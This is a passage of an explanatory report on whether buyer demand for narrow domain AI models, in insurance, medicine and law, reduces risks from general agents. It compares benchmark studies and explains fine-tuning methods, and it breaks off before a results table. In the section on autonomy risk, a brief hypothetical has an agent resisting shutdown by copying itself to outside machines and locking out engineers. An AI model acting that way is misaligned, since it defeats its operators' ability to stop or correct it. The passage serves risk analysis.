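# Whether buyer demand for narrow domain models reduces risks from general AI agents

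## What are narrow domain models and general agents?

An insurance company that wants AI to help settle claims can choose a general agent or a domain model. A general agent is software that uses an all-purpose AI model to plan and act over many steps, with tools, across many kinds of task. A domain model is one that developers have trained, or trained further, for a single field such as insurance. Hospitals and law firms face the same choice. Some writers on AI safety hope that if enough buyers choose domain models, general-purpose AI will become less dangerous for everyone.

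The German insurer Allianz chose general models in January 2026, when it announced a partnership with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The firms are building agents to handle motor and health claims from the first documents through processing. Allianz employees take over sensitive or very complex cases. The firms are also developing systems that log each decision with its rationale and data sources.

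*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised model for vehicle warranty claims. It is a small open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, that was trained further on about two million claims. It runs on local machines, so claim records stay inside the firm. It only proposes a repair, based on the customer's complaint and the mechanic's diagnosis, to help a human adjuster decide on the claim. On 200 checked cases it was right 81.5% of the time. Three models of similar size without the extra training were right 56% to 64% of the time, counting only answers clear enough to score, and 92% of one model's answers were too unclear to count.

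Either way, the insurer has to manage errors. *InsClaimBench* (2026), from Fudan and Nanjing universities, tested six language models on 3,780 motor, property and health cases based on real claim materials. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%.

### Models, systems and products

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do a wide range of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines it more fully by six features: large scale, variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, high performance, and potentially large impact through market reach and risk. Frontier models are the general-purpose models that perform at or near the top at a given time, so a model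 can lose that status when better ones appear.

A model is one component of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An agent is also a system. Developers build one by giving a model tools, such as memory, a browser or control of a computer, and adding code that lets it plan, act, look at the result and plan again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "generalist" for agents that could work across almost all tasks humans can perform. In a looser sense, the term covers agents that can do many kinds of task, including products that companies already buy.

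The terms for specialised systems are less precise. A domain model is specialised for one field but may keep many general abilities. A single-task model is designed from the start to turn one kind of input into one kind of output, such as weather observations into a forecast, and has no general abilities. A domain product is a tool for one profession, such as OpenEvidence for doctors. It is defined by who uses it, and may well run on a general-purpose model.

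Whether a model counts as single-task or general-purpose depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to related work such as designing peptides. These uses all fall within molecular biology, a much narrower range than that of a system that can also write software and send emails.

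### Four ways to build a specialised system

The most thorough method is to train a network from scratch using only data for the task. This makes the model's abilities themselves narrow. A network trained only on weather data has no language ability for a stranger to exploit and no general knowledge, and new instructions cannot give it either.

Developers can also make a domain model by fine-tuning, which means taking a general-purpose model, called the base model, and training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Pre-training a base model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A firm that fine-tunes benefits from that work but pays only for the further training. Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher, made its own model this way.

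Mo and colleagues used an economical version called low-rank adaptation. A language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. The team froze all of these and trained a small correction to each matrix they adapted:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

W₀ is the frozen matrix and W is the matrix the model uses. B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so their product is a correction the same size as W₀. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α controls the weight of the correction. Mo and colleagues set both r and α to 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 2%.

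The arithmetic matters for narrowness because removing the correction restores the complete base model. This kind of fine-tuning adds a strong tendency without deleting any of the old knowledge. The warranty model, for example, kept to the required output format in every test case, but all those cases were warranty claims, so they don't show how it would respond to other requests.

Some domain models are still general-purpose models because their developers try to preserve general skills during training. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, INS-S1, a family of insurance models from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The team mixed 110,000 general examples into the training so that the models would not forget their other skills. The largest version scored 90.14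 on the team's own insurance benchmark, compared with 84.23 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A smaller version scored 80.08 on general benchmarks, slightly above its base model's 79.22.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which someone must already have built. The warranty model also depended on distillation, since its base was an eight-billion-parameter model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled from R1, its large reasoning model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Whether the student is narrow depends on its training examples. A student trained only on claims decisions may learn little else, while one trained on a wide range of reasoning becomes a smaller general model.

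Wrapping a general-purpose model leaves its parameters unchanged. The vendor adds retrieval, which searches a document collection and gives the results to the model before it answers. The vendor also writes instructions to stick to one subject, such as insurance, and decides which tools the model can use. Retrieval narrows the information the model draws on but doesn't remove what it learned in training. Instructions narrow its behaviour only as far as it follows them, which may not be far. *OffTopicEval* (2025) measured how well language models assigned a single purpose refused requests outside it, and found them all highly unreliable, though extra reminders in the prompt helped substantially.

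Permissions limit an agent more reliably than instructions because ordinary software can enforce them. An agent with no connection to the payment system cannot pay a claim, whatever a user types. If a vendor relies on a new name, a professional-looking interface and a paragraph of instructions to make an agent narrow, the agent is narrow mostly in how it is marketed.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

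How dangerous an AI system is depends on more than its breadth. In 2025, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed sorting systems by three properties. The *Executive summary* of his essay Keep the Future Human defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. It defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

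Most software has one or two of three properties: autonomy, generality and high capability. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre gives the examples of a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general, but neither autonomous nor very capable) and AlphaGo, the Go program (very capable, but narrow). Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he thinks they will take serious effort to manage. He doesn't regard tools as automatically safe either, and compares a chainsaw, a dangerous tool, with a pet tiger.

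An international meeting of researchers produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a shared agenda for making general-purpose AI trustworthy. The researchers who met again in May 2026 to update it use Aguirre's three properties, and they regard systems with all three as the hardest to align or control. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have high autonomy and intelligence, but they think its low generality would make the risk of losing control of it negligible.

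They also treat each property as one that developers can limit separately. Developers can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a closed environment where its actions have little effect. They can try to limit generality by removing a model's knowledge of chosen high-risk subjects, though this technique, called unlearning, has so far proved hard to make robust. They can limit intelligence by using a model no more capable than the job requires. Bengio and colleagues suggest a further restriction, letting a system plan only over a short horizon, so that it has less room for complex and dangerous plans.

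By this measure, the insurer's two options differ in autonomy as well as breadth. The warranty model proposes a repair and stops, so it has almost no autonomy. Allianz's agents use a broad model and carry a claim through many steps. An insurer that replaced such an agent with a narrow claims model would reduce both generality and autonomy, and if the result were safer, either change might be the reason. The insurer could instead keep the general model and require a person's approval before each step, which would reduce autonomy but not generality.

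### Autonomy risk and misuse risk

Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system acting on its own causes serious harm that its operators did not intend or cannot stop. For example, an agent told to keep a company's servers running might treat a shutdown as a failure, copy itself to outside machines and lock out the engineers. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a full loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

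Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do serious harm. For example, a criminal group might have a model find weaknesses in a hospital's software and write the code to exploit them. This risk is less hypothetical, since the same report describes criminals and state-associated attackers using general-purpose AI in their operations, and a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

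The distinction matters because narrowing a system could affect the risk that it evades its operators differently from the risk that someone misuses it. An agent probably needs several kinds of competence at once to evade its operators, while a person with a harmful plan may need help in only one field and can supply the rest.

### The claim in four links

Several recent papers favour narrow or simpler AI systems, at least for some uses. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, recommends that agencies choose a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and the data, methods and expertise to build it exist. Such a tool is far easier to check because its tasks are bounded and its outputs are measurable. The paper also acknowledges that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes a similar view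 of safety-critical settings, where simpler models may better suit the methods of safety engineering. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) adds that specialised systems have industrial value, and that the familiar objections to specialisation depend on the situation of human workers, which machines do not share.

These arguments are mainly about the system the buyer uses. A police force that buys a narrow tool can test it, but that doesn't mean there are fewer general agents in the world or that anyone is building them more slowly. Aguirre expects AI companies to put their resources into smaller, more specialised systems after governments cap the computing power that goes into AI. The claim examined here relies on buyers instead of governments. It depends on four conditions, which may hold for one of the two risks but not the other.

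1. Specialised models are good enough. The claims model has to do the insurer's work about as well as the general agent would, at a price the insurer will pay. Otherwise choosing it is a sacrifice, and few firms will make it for the sake of other people's safety.

2. They are narrower in fact. An insurer could switch to a model like INS-S1, or to a wrapped general-purpose model with an insurance label, and have as much general ability on its servers as before.

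3. Buyers move to them in large numbers, and use them in place of general agents. Buying both would not count for much, yet there are good reasons to buy both. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, warns that a domain model can be excellent inside its field and brittle just outside it, and recommends keeping a route to a broader model or a person for the cases it cannot handle.

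4. The move reduces the supply or use of risky general agents, rather than relocating them. If insurers buy less, prices may fall or computing capacity may come free, and other customers may take up the slack. Leakage is the share of the cut that disappears in this way. Should insurers cut their use of general agents by 100 units and software companies add 60 as a result, leakage is 60% and total use falls by only 40. Supply raises a separate problem, since a developer that expects large returns from the next frontier model may train it whether or not insurers are among the customers.

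## Do specialised systems match general models in medicine?

Several studies have compared specialised and general AI in medicine, with conflicting results. Hundreds of thousands of US doctors use AI tools made for clinicians (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). OpenEvidence, which claims to lead this market, offers a free, ad-supported service that searches medical journals and writes answers with references. The publisher Wolters Kluwer sells a rival, UpToDate Expert AI. In June 2026, two academic teams compared OpenEvidence with leading general-purpose models. One team found it worse on every test, while the other found it better on every measure.

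### The NYU study

The first team works mainly at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported early results from two public sets of test questions. *Nature Medicine* published a fuller version on June 12, 2026, which used newer models and added a test on questions from practising doctors. That version compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

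The first test was 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second was 500 items from HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI in which a model replies to a health conversation and earns points against a checklist. GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude graded these replies by majority vote, although they were also contestants. For the third test the team took 100 questions that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve doctors marked the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Here the team also included AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with its search results. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the scores:

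| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The gaps vary widely between tests. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on MedQA, and the two were 14 points apart on HealthBench. On the doctors' questions, the general models led OpenEvidence by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and OpenEvidence did about as well as the free Google summary.

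The journal's *Peer Review File* for the study reports that all twelve doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, though most of their marks were within a point of each other. The ranking of the two groups of systems is therefore more reliable than the mark for any one answer.

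OpenEvidence got its lowest marks for clarity, an average of 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. But in optional notes on low-scoring answers, the doctors mentioned a safety-critical omission 12 times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general model, which suggests that communication wasn't its only weakness. The doctors' formal flags for harmful or invented content showed no significant difference between systems. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models.

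### The objections to it

The first version sent to reviewers used only the two public benchmarks. One reviewer pointed out that the general models might have been trained on those questions and answers. The same reviewer objected that an OpenAI model was grading OpenAI's benchmark while another OpenAI model came top. In response, the team added the two other graders and the 100 doctors' questions, which had never been public. It now treats the doctors' marks as its main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. This removes the contamination concern from the main evidence, but the MedQA and HealthBench scores remain open to doubt.

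OpenEvidence still made contamination central to its public criticism. It also objected to HealthBench's checklists, and Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, relays its example of an answer that lost 20% for lacking a particular email header. Kucharski also recalls that the company advertised a perfect score on the medical licensing exam in 2025. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company announced a score of 100% on MedQA for its new Darwin model. If contamination makes MedQA a poor test of Gemini, a perfect score on it is also weak evidence of Darwin's ability.

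The reviewers' complaint about unequal conditions is harder to answer. The team sent questions to the general models through an API, a connection for software, and controlled the settings. The clinical tools had no public API, so the researchers typed each question into a web page, where hidden instructions and length limits may have changed the answers. They collected some of OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and all of the general models' answers in February 2026. Because OpenEvidence changes often, part of the test may have compared a version several months older than the general models.

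OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's claim that the NYU researchers asked for an API to power a competing medical AI, and that the paper followed after the company declined. OpenEvidence asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests as the rules required. Even if the company's account is accurate, bias could more easily have entered through the choice of the 100 questions than through the marking, because the twelve doctors did not know whose answers they were marking. The team has released only a sample of the questions.

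### The study on OpenEvidence's questions

Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached other researchers about a new comparison three days after the NYU paper came out. They had a preprint ready less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June.

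In this study 149 practising US doctors saw two answers side by side, with the systems' names hidden, on questions from their own specialty. They made 1,156 comparisons. For each pair they chose the better answer, or called it a tie, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, completeness and ease of checking. Feng and colleagues then computed a win difference for each system:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

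On accuracy, for example, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%. The rest were ties. The win difference for that pair is 45.0 − 14.7, or 30.3 percentage points. A system's overall figure is the average over its three opponents, and can run from −100 (it always loses) to 100 (it always wins). These are the results for doctors who saw the answers without citations, the main analysis:

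| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

The win difference of 24.7 on accuracy measures how often doctors preferred an answer, however slightly, not how much more often OpenEvidence was right. When Feng and colleagues counted only cases where a doctor thought one answer "much better", the figure fell to 9.6, which is still clearly above zero.

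Each row of the table adds up to about zero because every win for one system is a loss for another. Claude and Gemini are close to zero on accuracy because their wins over GPT-5.5 roughly cancel their losses to OpenEvidence. Doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairs. OpenEvidence still had a win difference of 17.2 on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one, so length doesn't explain its lead.

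OpenEvidence's largest lead was in the quality of its sources, which is what the company sells. In a separate study, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 of its citations and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references support the claims they were cited for.

The main weakness of the study by Feng and colleagues is OpenEvidence's involvement. The company helped to plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the participants. It emailed 12,000 doctors and 1.2% completed the evaluation, so the participants may well be unusual. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and might have recognised its style or simply preferred it.

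None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence. They fixed the statistical plan in advance, the statistician worked without knowing which system was which, and they published the questions, answers and ratings. Doctors without an account also preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders. The company's money alone seems unlikely to have produced that result, but its choice of questions could have helped.

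### Why the two studies disagree

Each team took its real-life questions from doctors using the kind of system that won its comparison. NYU's came from users of a version of GPT, and the second team's came from users of OpenEvidence. Doctors may well use the two for different work. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each study tested the systems on questions that doctors already thought suited the winner.

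Oermann also told Palmer that NYU's doctors asked short questions, while the questions in the other study were far longer. But some of those were short too, including a published example about what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass.

The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench. The NYU team scored each answer to these questions against a checklist, and OpenEvidence finished 14 to 25 points behind the general models. Feng and colleagues asked doctors to compare pairs of answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and the doctors preferred OpenEvidence, with a win difference of 14.1 on accuracy. The NYU team used OpenEvidence's web page, while Feng and colleagues used its API and a newer version of the product.

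Nobody has yet separated these causes. The use of AI graders at NYU seems unlikely to be the only cause, since Feng and colleagues also had general models grade the answers to OpenEvidence's questions, and the grades usually matched the doctors' views on which system was best.

### A third test, based on harm

In July a third group published results that favour the clinical tools and are more independent of the companies. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a benchmark of medical advice the previous December. It has 100 cases based on requests for advice that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variations on them. For each case, doctors rated possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. A system makes a severe error if it recommends an action that three doctors all rated as most harmful, or omits one that all three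 rated as most beneficial.

The July version tested 20 general and medical language models in its main analysis, along with four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. According to Palmer, the clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. A doctor who followed the advice blindly would risk serious harm in those cases. Doing nothing carried the same risk in 37% of cases. Most of the severe errors were omissions, for both kinds of system.

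Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both by hand, through their ordinary interfaces, and through an API, and the manual scores were lower every time. The two rounds took place on slightly different dates, so the interface may not be the only cause, but lower manual scores are what one would expect if typing questions into a web page had put OpenEvidence at a disadvantage in the NYU study.

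The benchmark has its own selection problem, because companies decide whether to provide an API, and UpToDate's owner did not take part. The researchers had also shared earlier manual results with the companies and published sample cases before the final tests. After Doximity came first, OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, complained about "re-tests" to Lazarus (2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*). To check whether training on the public cases could explain the results, Wu and colleagues deliberately trained two models on them. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, a pattern that none of the systems in the comparison showed. The differences among the four clinical tools were also too small to be statistically significant, so Doximity's first place is little evidence that it is the best of them.

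The NOHARM result is the best evidence that a specialised medical product can beat a general chatbot at a demanding clinical task. But the general models gave clearer and more complete answers to the short everyday questions in the NYU study. Together, the three studies suggest that many doctors could choose clinical tools without giving up much, and that the better choice depends on the question.

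### A contest between products

None of this shows that a narrower model can match a general one. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are medical products, but a reviewer of the NYU paper noted that both are large language models "at their core". Their developers have not published the architectures, base models or training methods, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much general ability the underlying models have. The general models in both June studies also had web search turned on, so both studies compared language models that could look things up.

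Some of the clinical tools' advantage seems to come from work that anyone with access to a general model could copy. When Wu and colleagues added instructions and an example that encouraged complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The researchers think the clinical tools already had carefully written instructions of their own. The clinical tools stayed ahead with either kind of prompt, so instructions don't explain the whole advantage. Feng and colleagues similarly interpret their own result as evidence for the value of engineering and customisation, not as evidence that general models are unable to do the job.

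By contrast, the NYU team concluded that scale and broad reasoning may matter more than medical tuning for some tasks. Its data can't establish this, because the team didn't know what was inside the clinical tools. One reviewer suggested another explanation, that general models do well because their developers spend so much on them and update them so often. If that progress slowed, medical tuning might become more valuable. The team agreed and proposed to describe its results as a snapshot.

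Whether a medical product runs on a general-purpose model matters little to a hospital that only wants good answers. But it matters a great deal to the claim that demand for narrow models reduces risks from general agents, because the general-purpose model's developer may still get paid when the hospital buys the product.

### Models trained for medicine

A domain model whose training is public provides a better test of specialisation, and Google's MedGemma is the most useful example. Google made this family of open-weight models by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical material. The family includes a 4-billion-parameter version, which accepts images as well as text, and a 27-billion-parameter version.

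The paper *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares the MedGemma models with their general counterparts and with much larger systems. The larger and more expensive models often did better overall. MedGemma did best relative to its size on medical images, where it surpassed substantially larger general models. This makes some sense, since a general model was probably trained on far more medical prose than X-rays or tissue slides, so extra training on images adds more.

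The small version, MedGemma 4B, also cost one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. For a hospital with many images and a limited budget, that saving could outweigh a moderate loss of accuracy.

MedGemma kept nearly all of its general ability. It scored only slightly below general models of the same size on MMLU Pro and Global MMLU Lite, which test knowledge across many subjects, and on MMMU, which combines text with images. Its developers see this as an advantage because medical work also requires a model to follow instructions and deal with varied users. This also counts against the second link in the safety claim, that specialised models are actually narrower.

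Other medical models have a weaker record. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma frequently ranked second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The 500-fold saving applies to MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version, so a buyer can't assume that one model offers both that saving and this ranking.

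The HIV researchers warn against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, because the models they compared also differed in age, size and overall ability. A medical model built on an old base can do worse than a new general model even if the medical training helped it a lot. The researchers also suggest that such training can do harm, because journal articles and clinical notes don't cover the full variety of real conversations, and a model can lose some of its general reasoning ability while it learns the new material.

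The fairest way to measure the effect of medical training is to compare a model with the base model it was trained from. A hospital deciding what to buy also needs to compare it with the other models on sale, because a medical model that improves greatly on its base may still be worse than the latest frontier model.

Old comparisons can also favour the specialised model. *GastroGPT* describes a gastroenterology model that beat three general models on ten simulated cases. A panel of experts who did not know which model had written each response gave it an average of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. Those general models are now several generations old and the sample was small, so the result gives little reason to expect that GastroGPT would beat a current frontier model.

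High scores on a medical benchmark also may not carry over to other cases. Wu and colleagues trained two models on their public cases, and one of them, a small MedGemma, became almost perfect on those cases without becoming comparably good on the private ones. A vendor could produce a high score in the same way, deliberately or by accident, so a hospital would do better to test a domain model on its own cases.

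The NYU team suggests that hospitals develop specialised language models from their own data and use general-purpose models alongside them for less sensitive tasks. Its study didn't test any models developed this way.

### Effects on patients

Doctors and companies on both sides agree that effects on patients matter more than benchmark scores, but there is very little evidence about those effects. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Rodman thinks patient outcomes may be the wrong standard for OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which he regards as reference works, and few people would expect a reference work such as a textbook to have a measurable effect on mortality.

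In the comparison closest to a clinical trial, Wu and colleagues gave 101 US doctors six written cases each and asked for treatment plans. The doctors had conventional resources for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two and any tool they liked for two. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still scored below those of leading models working alone. The doctors often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4, and when they used the chatbot, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average. If they had added everything it suggested, the combined plans would have been better than both the doctors' original plans and the chatbot's.

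Evidence from clinics suggests that results also depend on how doctors use a tool's advice. Kucharski describes an analysis of an AI tool in Kenyan primary care that covered almost 1,500 patient visits. The tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. Yet clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested changes to their notes, and when they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt a harmful recommendation than a beneficial one. A hospital might therefore gain more by changing how its doctors work with a tool than by replacing a general tool with a specialised one.

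Better studies are possible. Oermann suggests tracking the patients of doctors with and without access to language models. Nadler, who disagrees with him on most other points, wants to compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths at hospitals that happened to adopt different tools. Randomised trials would be more convincing, but Jonathan Chen, one of the senior researchers on NOHARM, told Palmer that the technology changes faster than such trials can be completed. By the time a trial finished, hospitals would probably be choosing between different products.

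## Do specialised models match general ones in law and finance?

Legal models provide evidence that is missing for the leading medical products, because two companies have published which general-purpose models they started from and how they trained them further. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, launched a model called Thomson in August 2026. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has published early results for a model called Tenet. Researchers can use this information to investigate how much of a legal tool's advantage comes from specialised training and how much from private data and search, whereas earlier tests could only compare finished products.

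### Legal research tools and ChatGPT

Retrieval has made legal research tools more accurate, but by much less than vendors suggested when they advertised it as a cure for invented citations. For the Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. GPT-4 without search made such errors in 43% of its answers. Some of the tools' errors were hard to spot because the cited case was real but didn't support the point.

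By October 2025 a general product with web search was about as accurate as specialised ones. *VLAIR*, a study by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with practising lawyers, who could use any resource except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions and reference answers. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing the source of each.

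The three legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, and so did ChatGPT. The lawyers scored 71%, according to LawSites, a legal technology news site. The legal tools did better on what Vals AI calls authoritativeness, which means citing relevant and valid sources. They averaged 76% on this measure and ChatGPT scored 70%. Vals AI combined its three measures as follows:

overall score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × authoritativeness + 0.1 × appropriateness

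Appropriateness measures whether a lawyer could share the answer with a client or colleague as it stands. A six-point lead in authoritativeness adds 2.4 points to the overall score. All four products finished within four points of each other, so better sources account for more than half of the legal tools' average lead.

ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal tools on five types of question, and it did just as well on questions that involved several jurisdictions, where most of the others did worse. The legal tools sometimes gave no answer because of a technical fault or because they found no suitable source. When ChatGPT failed to find a ruling or statute, it answered from its general knowledge, which often earned it some marks, though a lawyer might reasonably prefer to be told that nothing was found.

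The study's main weakness is that Vals AI tested only products whose makers agreed to take part, and let them withdraw before publication, so the maker of a weak product could easily keep its results out. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and that a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew. The results therefore cover only three smaller companies. The study also allowed no follow-up prompts, whereas a lawyer would normally refine a search.

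The nearest equivalent from 2026, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, tests models instead of products. Every model gets the same tools for searching case law and the web, and an answer counts as correct only if it contains everything that practising lawyers listed as essential. On November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the 91 models with 55.8%, and general-purpose models also took the next few places. GLM Legal, an entry whose name suggests a legal specialism, scored 41.8% and cost about five cents per question, compared with $8.74 for the leader. But MiMo V2.6 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 47.1% for 18 cents per question, so a buyer looking for cheap legal research does not have to choose a specialised model.

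### How Thomson Reuters built its model

In its press release, Thomson Reuters (2026) described Thomson's starting point only as a strong open-source foundation. The company's chief technology officer named the base as Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* (Constantin, 2026). The technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues), confirms this and gives the version as Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. The team also made a smaller Thomson from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Unlike the warranty team, which trained a small correction to a frozen model, the Thomson team updated all of the parameters.

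The researchers first changed the model's values, because Qwen's answers on politically contested subjects were a concern for a company that sells to lawyers and journalists. They measured the average difference between the model's internal activity on sensitive prompts and on neutral ones, and edited its parameters to suppress that difference. They then trained the model to prefer answers that follow a publicly written set of principles. On a test of political neutrality, the base model scored 51.5% and the finished Thomson model scored 97.3%.

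In the next stage, the team taught the model law by training it further on 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), selected from a collection of more than 19 trillion. About a third came from the company's own documents, such as court opinions, statutes and practitioner guides. Another third was synthetic text that a model produced by rewriting those documents, for example turning a dense judgment into a lesson with questions and answers. The rest was general material, such as mathematics, code and web text, included to help the model retain what it had already learned.

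This training still damaged the model's other skills, so the team blended the new parameters with the old ones:

W = (1 − m) × W_before + m × W_after

Here m is the share of the newly trained model in the blend. If training moved a parameter from 1.0 to 2.0 and m is 0.3, the blended value is 1.3. The team found that heavy training followed by blending with a relatively low m worked better than light training. Gentler methods, including low-rank adaptation, protected general skills but taught the models correspondingly less law. After the later stages of training, models made with these methods were no better than models made without the earlier training on legal text.

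The last stage taught the model to use its knowledge. The researchers first trained it to favour the better of two answers. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. Some of these tasks required long research with the company's own search tools, and the scores rewarded complete answers with accurate citations. During the first round, the share of the smaller model's claims supported by its citations rose from about 47% to 65%.

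The final training run of the large model took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing. The whole project cost about $40 million over two years, according to Gillin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work*. Most of that paid for research, experiments and infrastructure that the company can reuse. The larger figure is the better guide for a firm starting from scratch, though it excludes what Alibaba spent on Qwen. Such a project is cheap only as long as other developers keep training strong general-purpose models and releasing them for free.

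### What the training added

Because Chen and colleagues tested Thomson and its base under the same conditions, with the same tools where a test called for any, the difference between the two is a fair measure of the training. These are some of their results, in percent:

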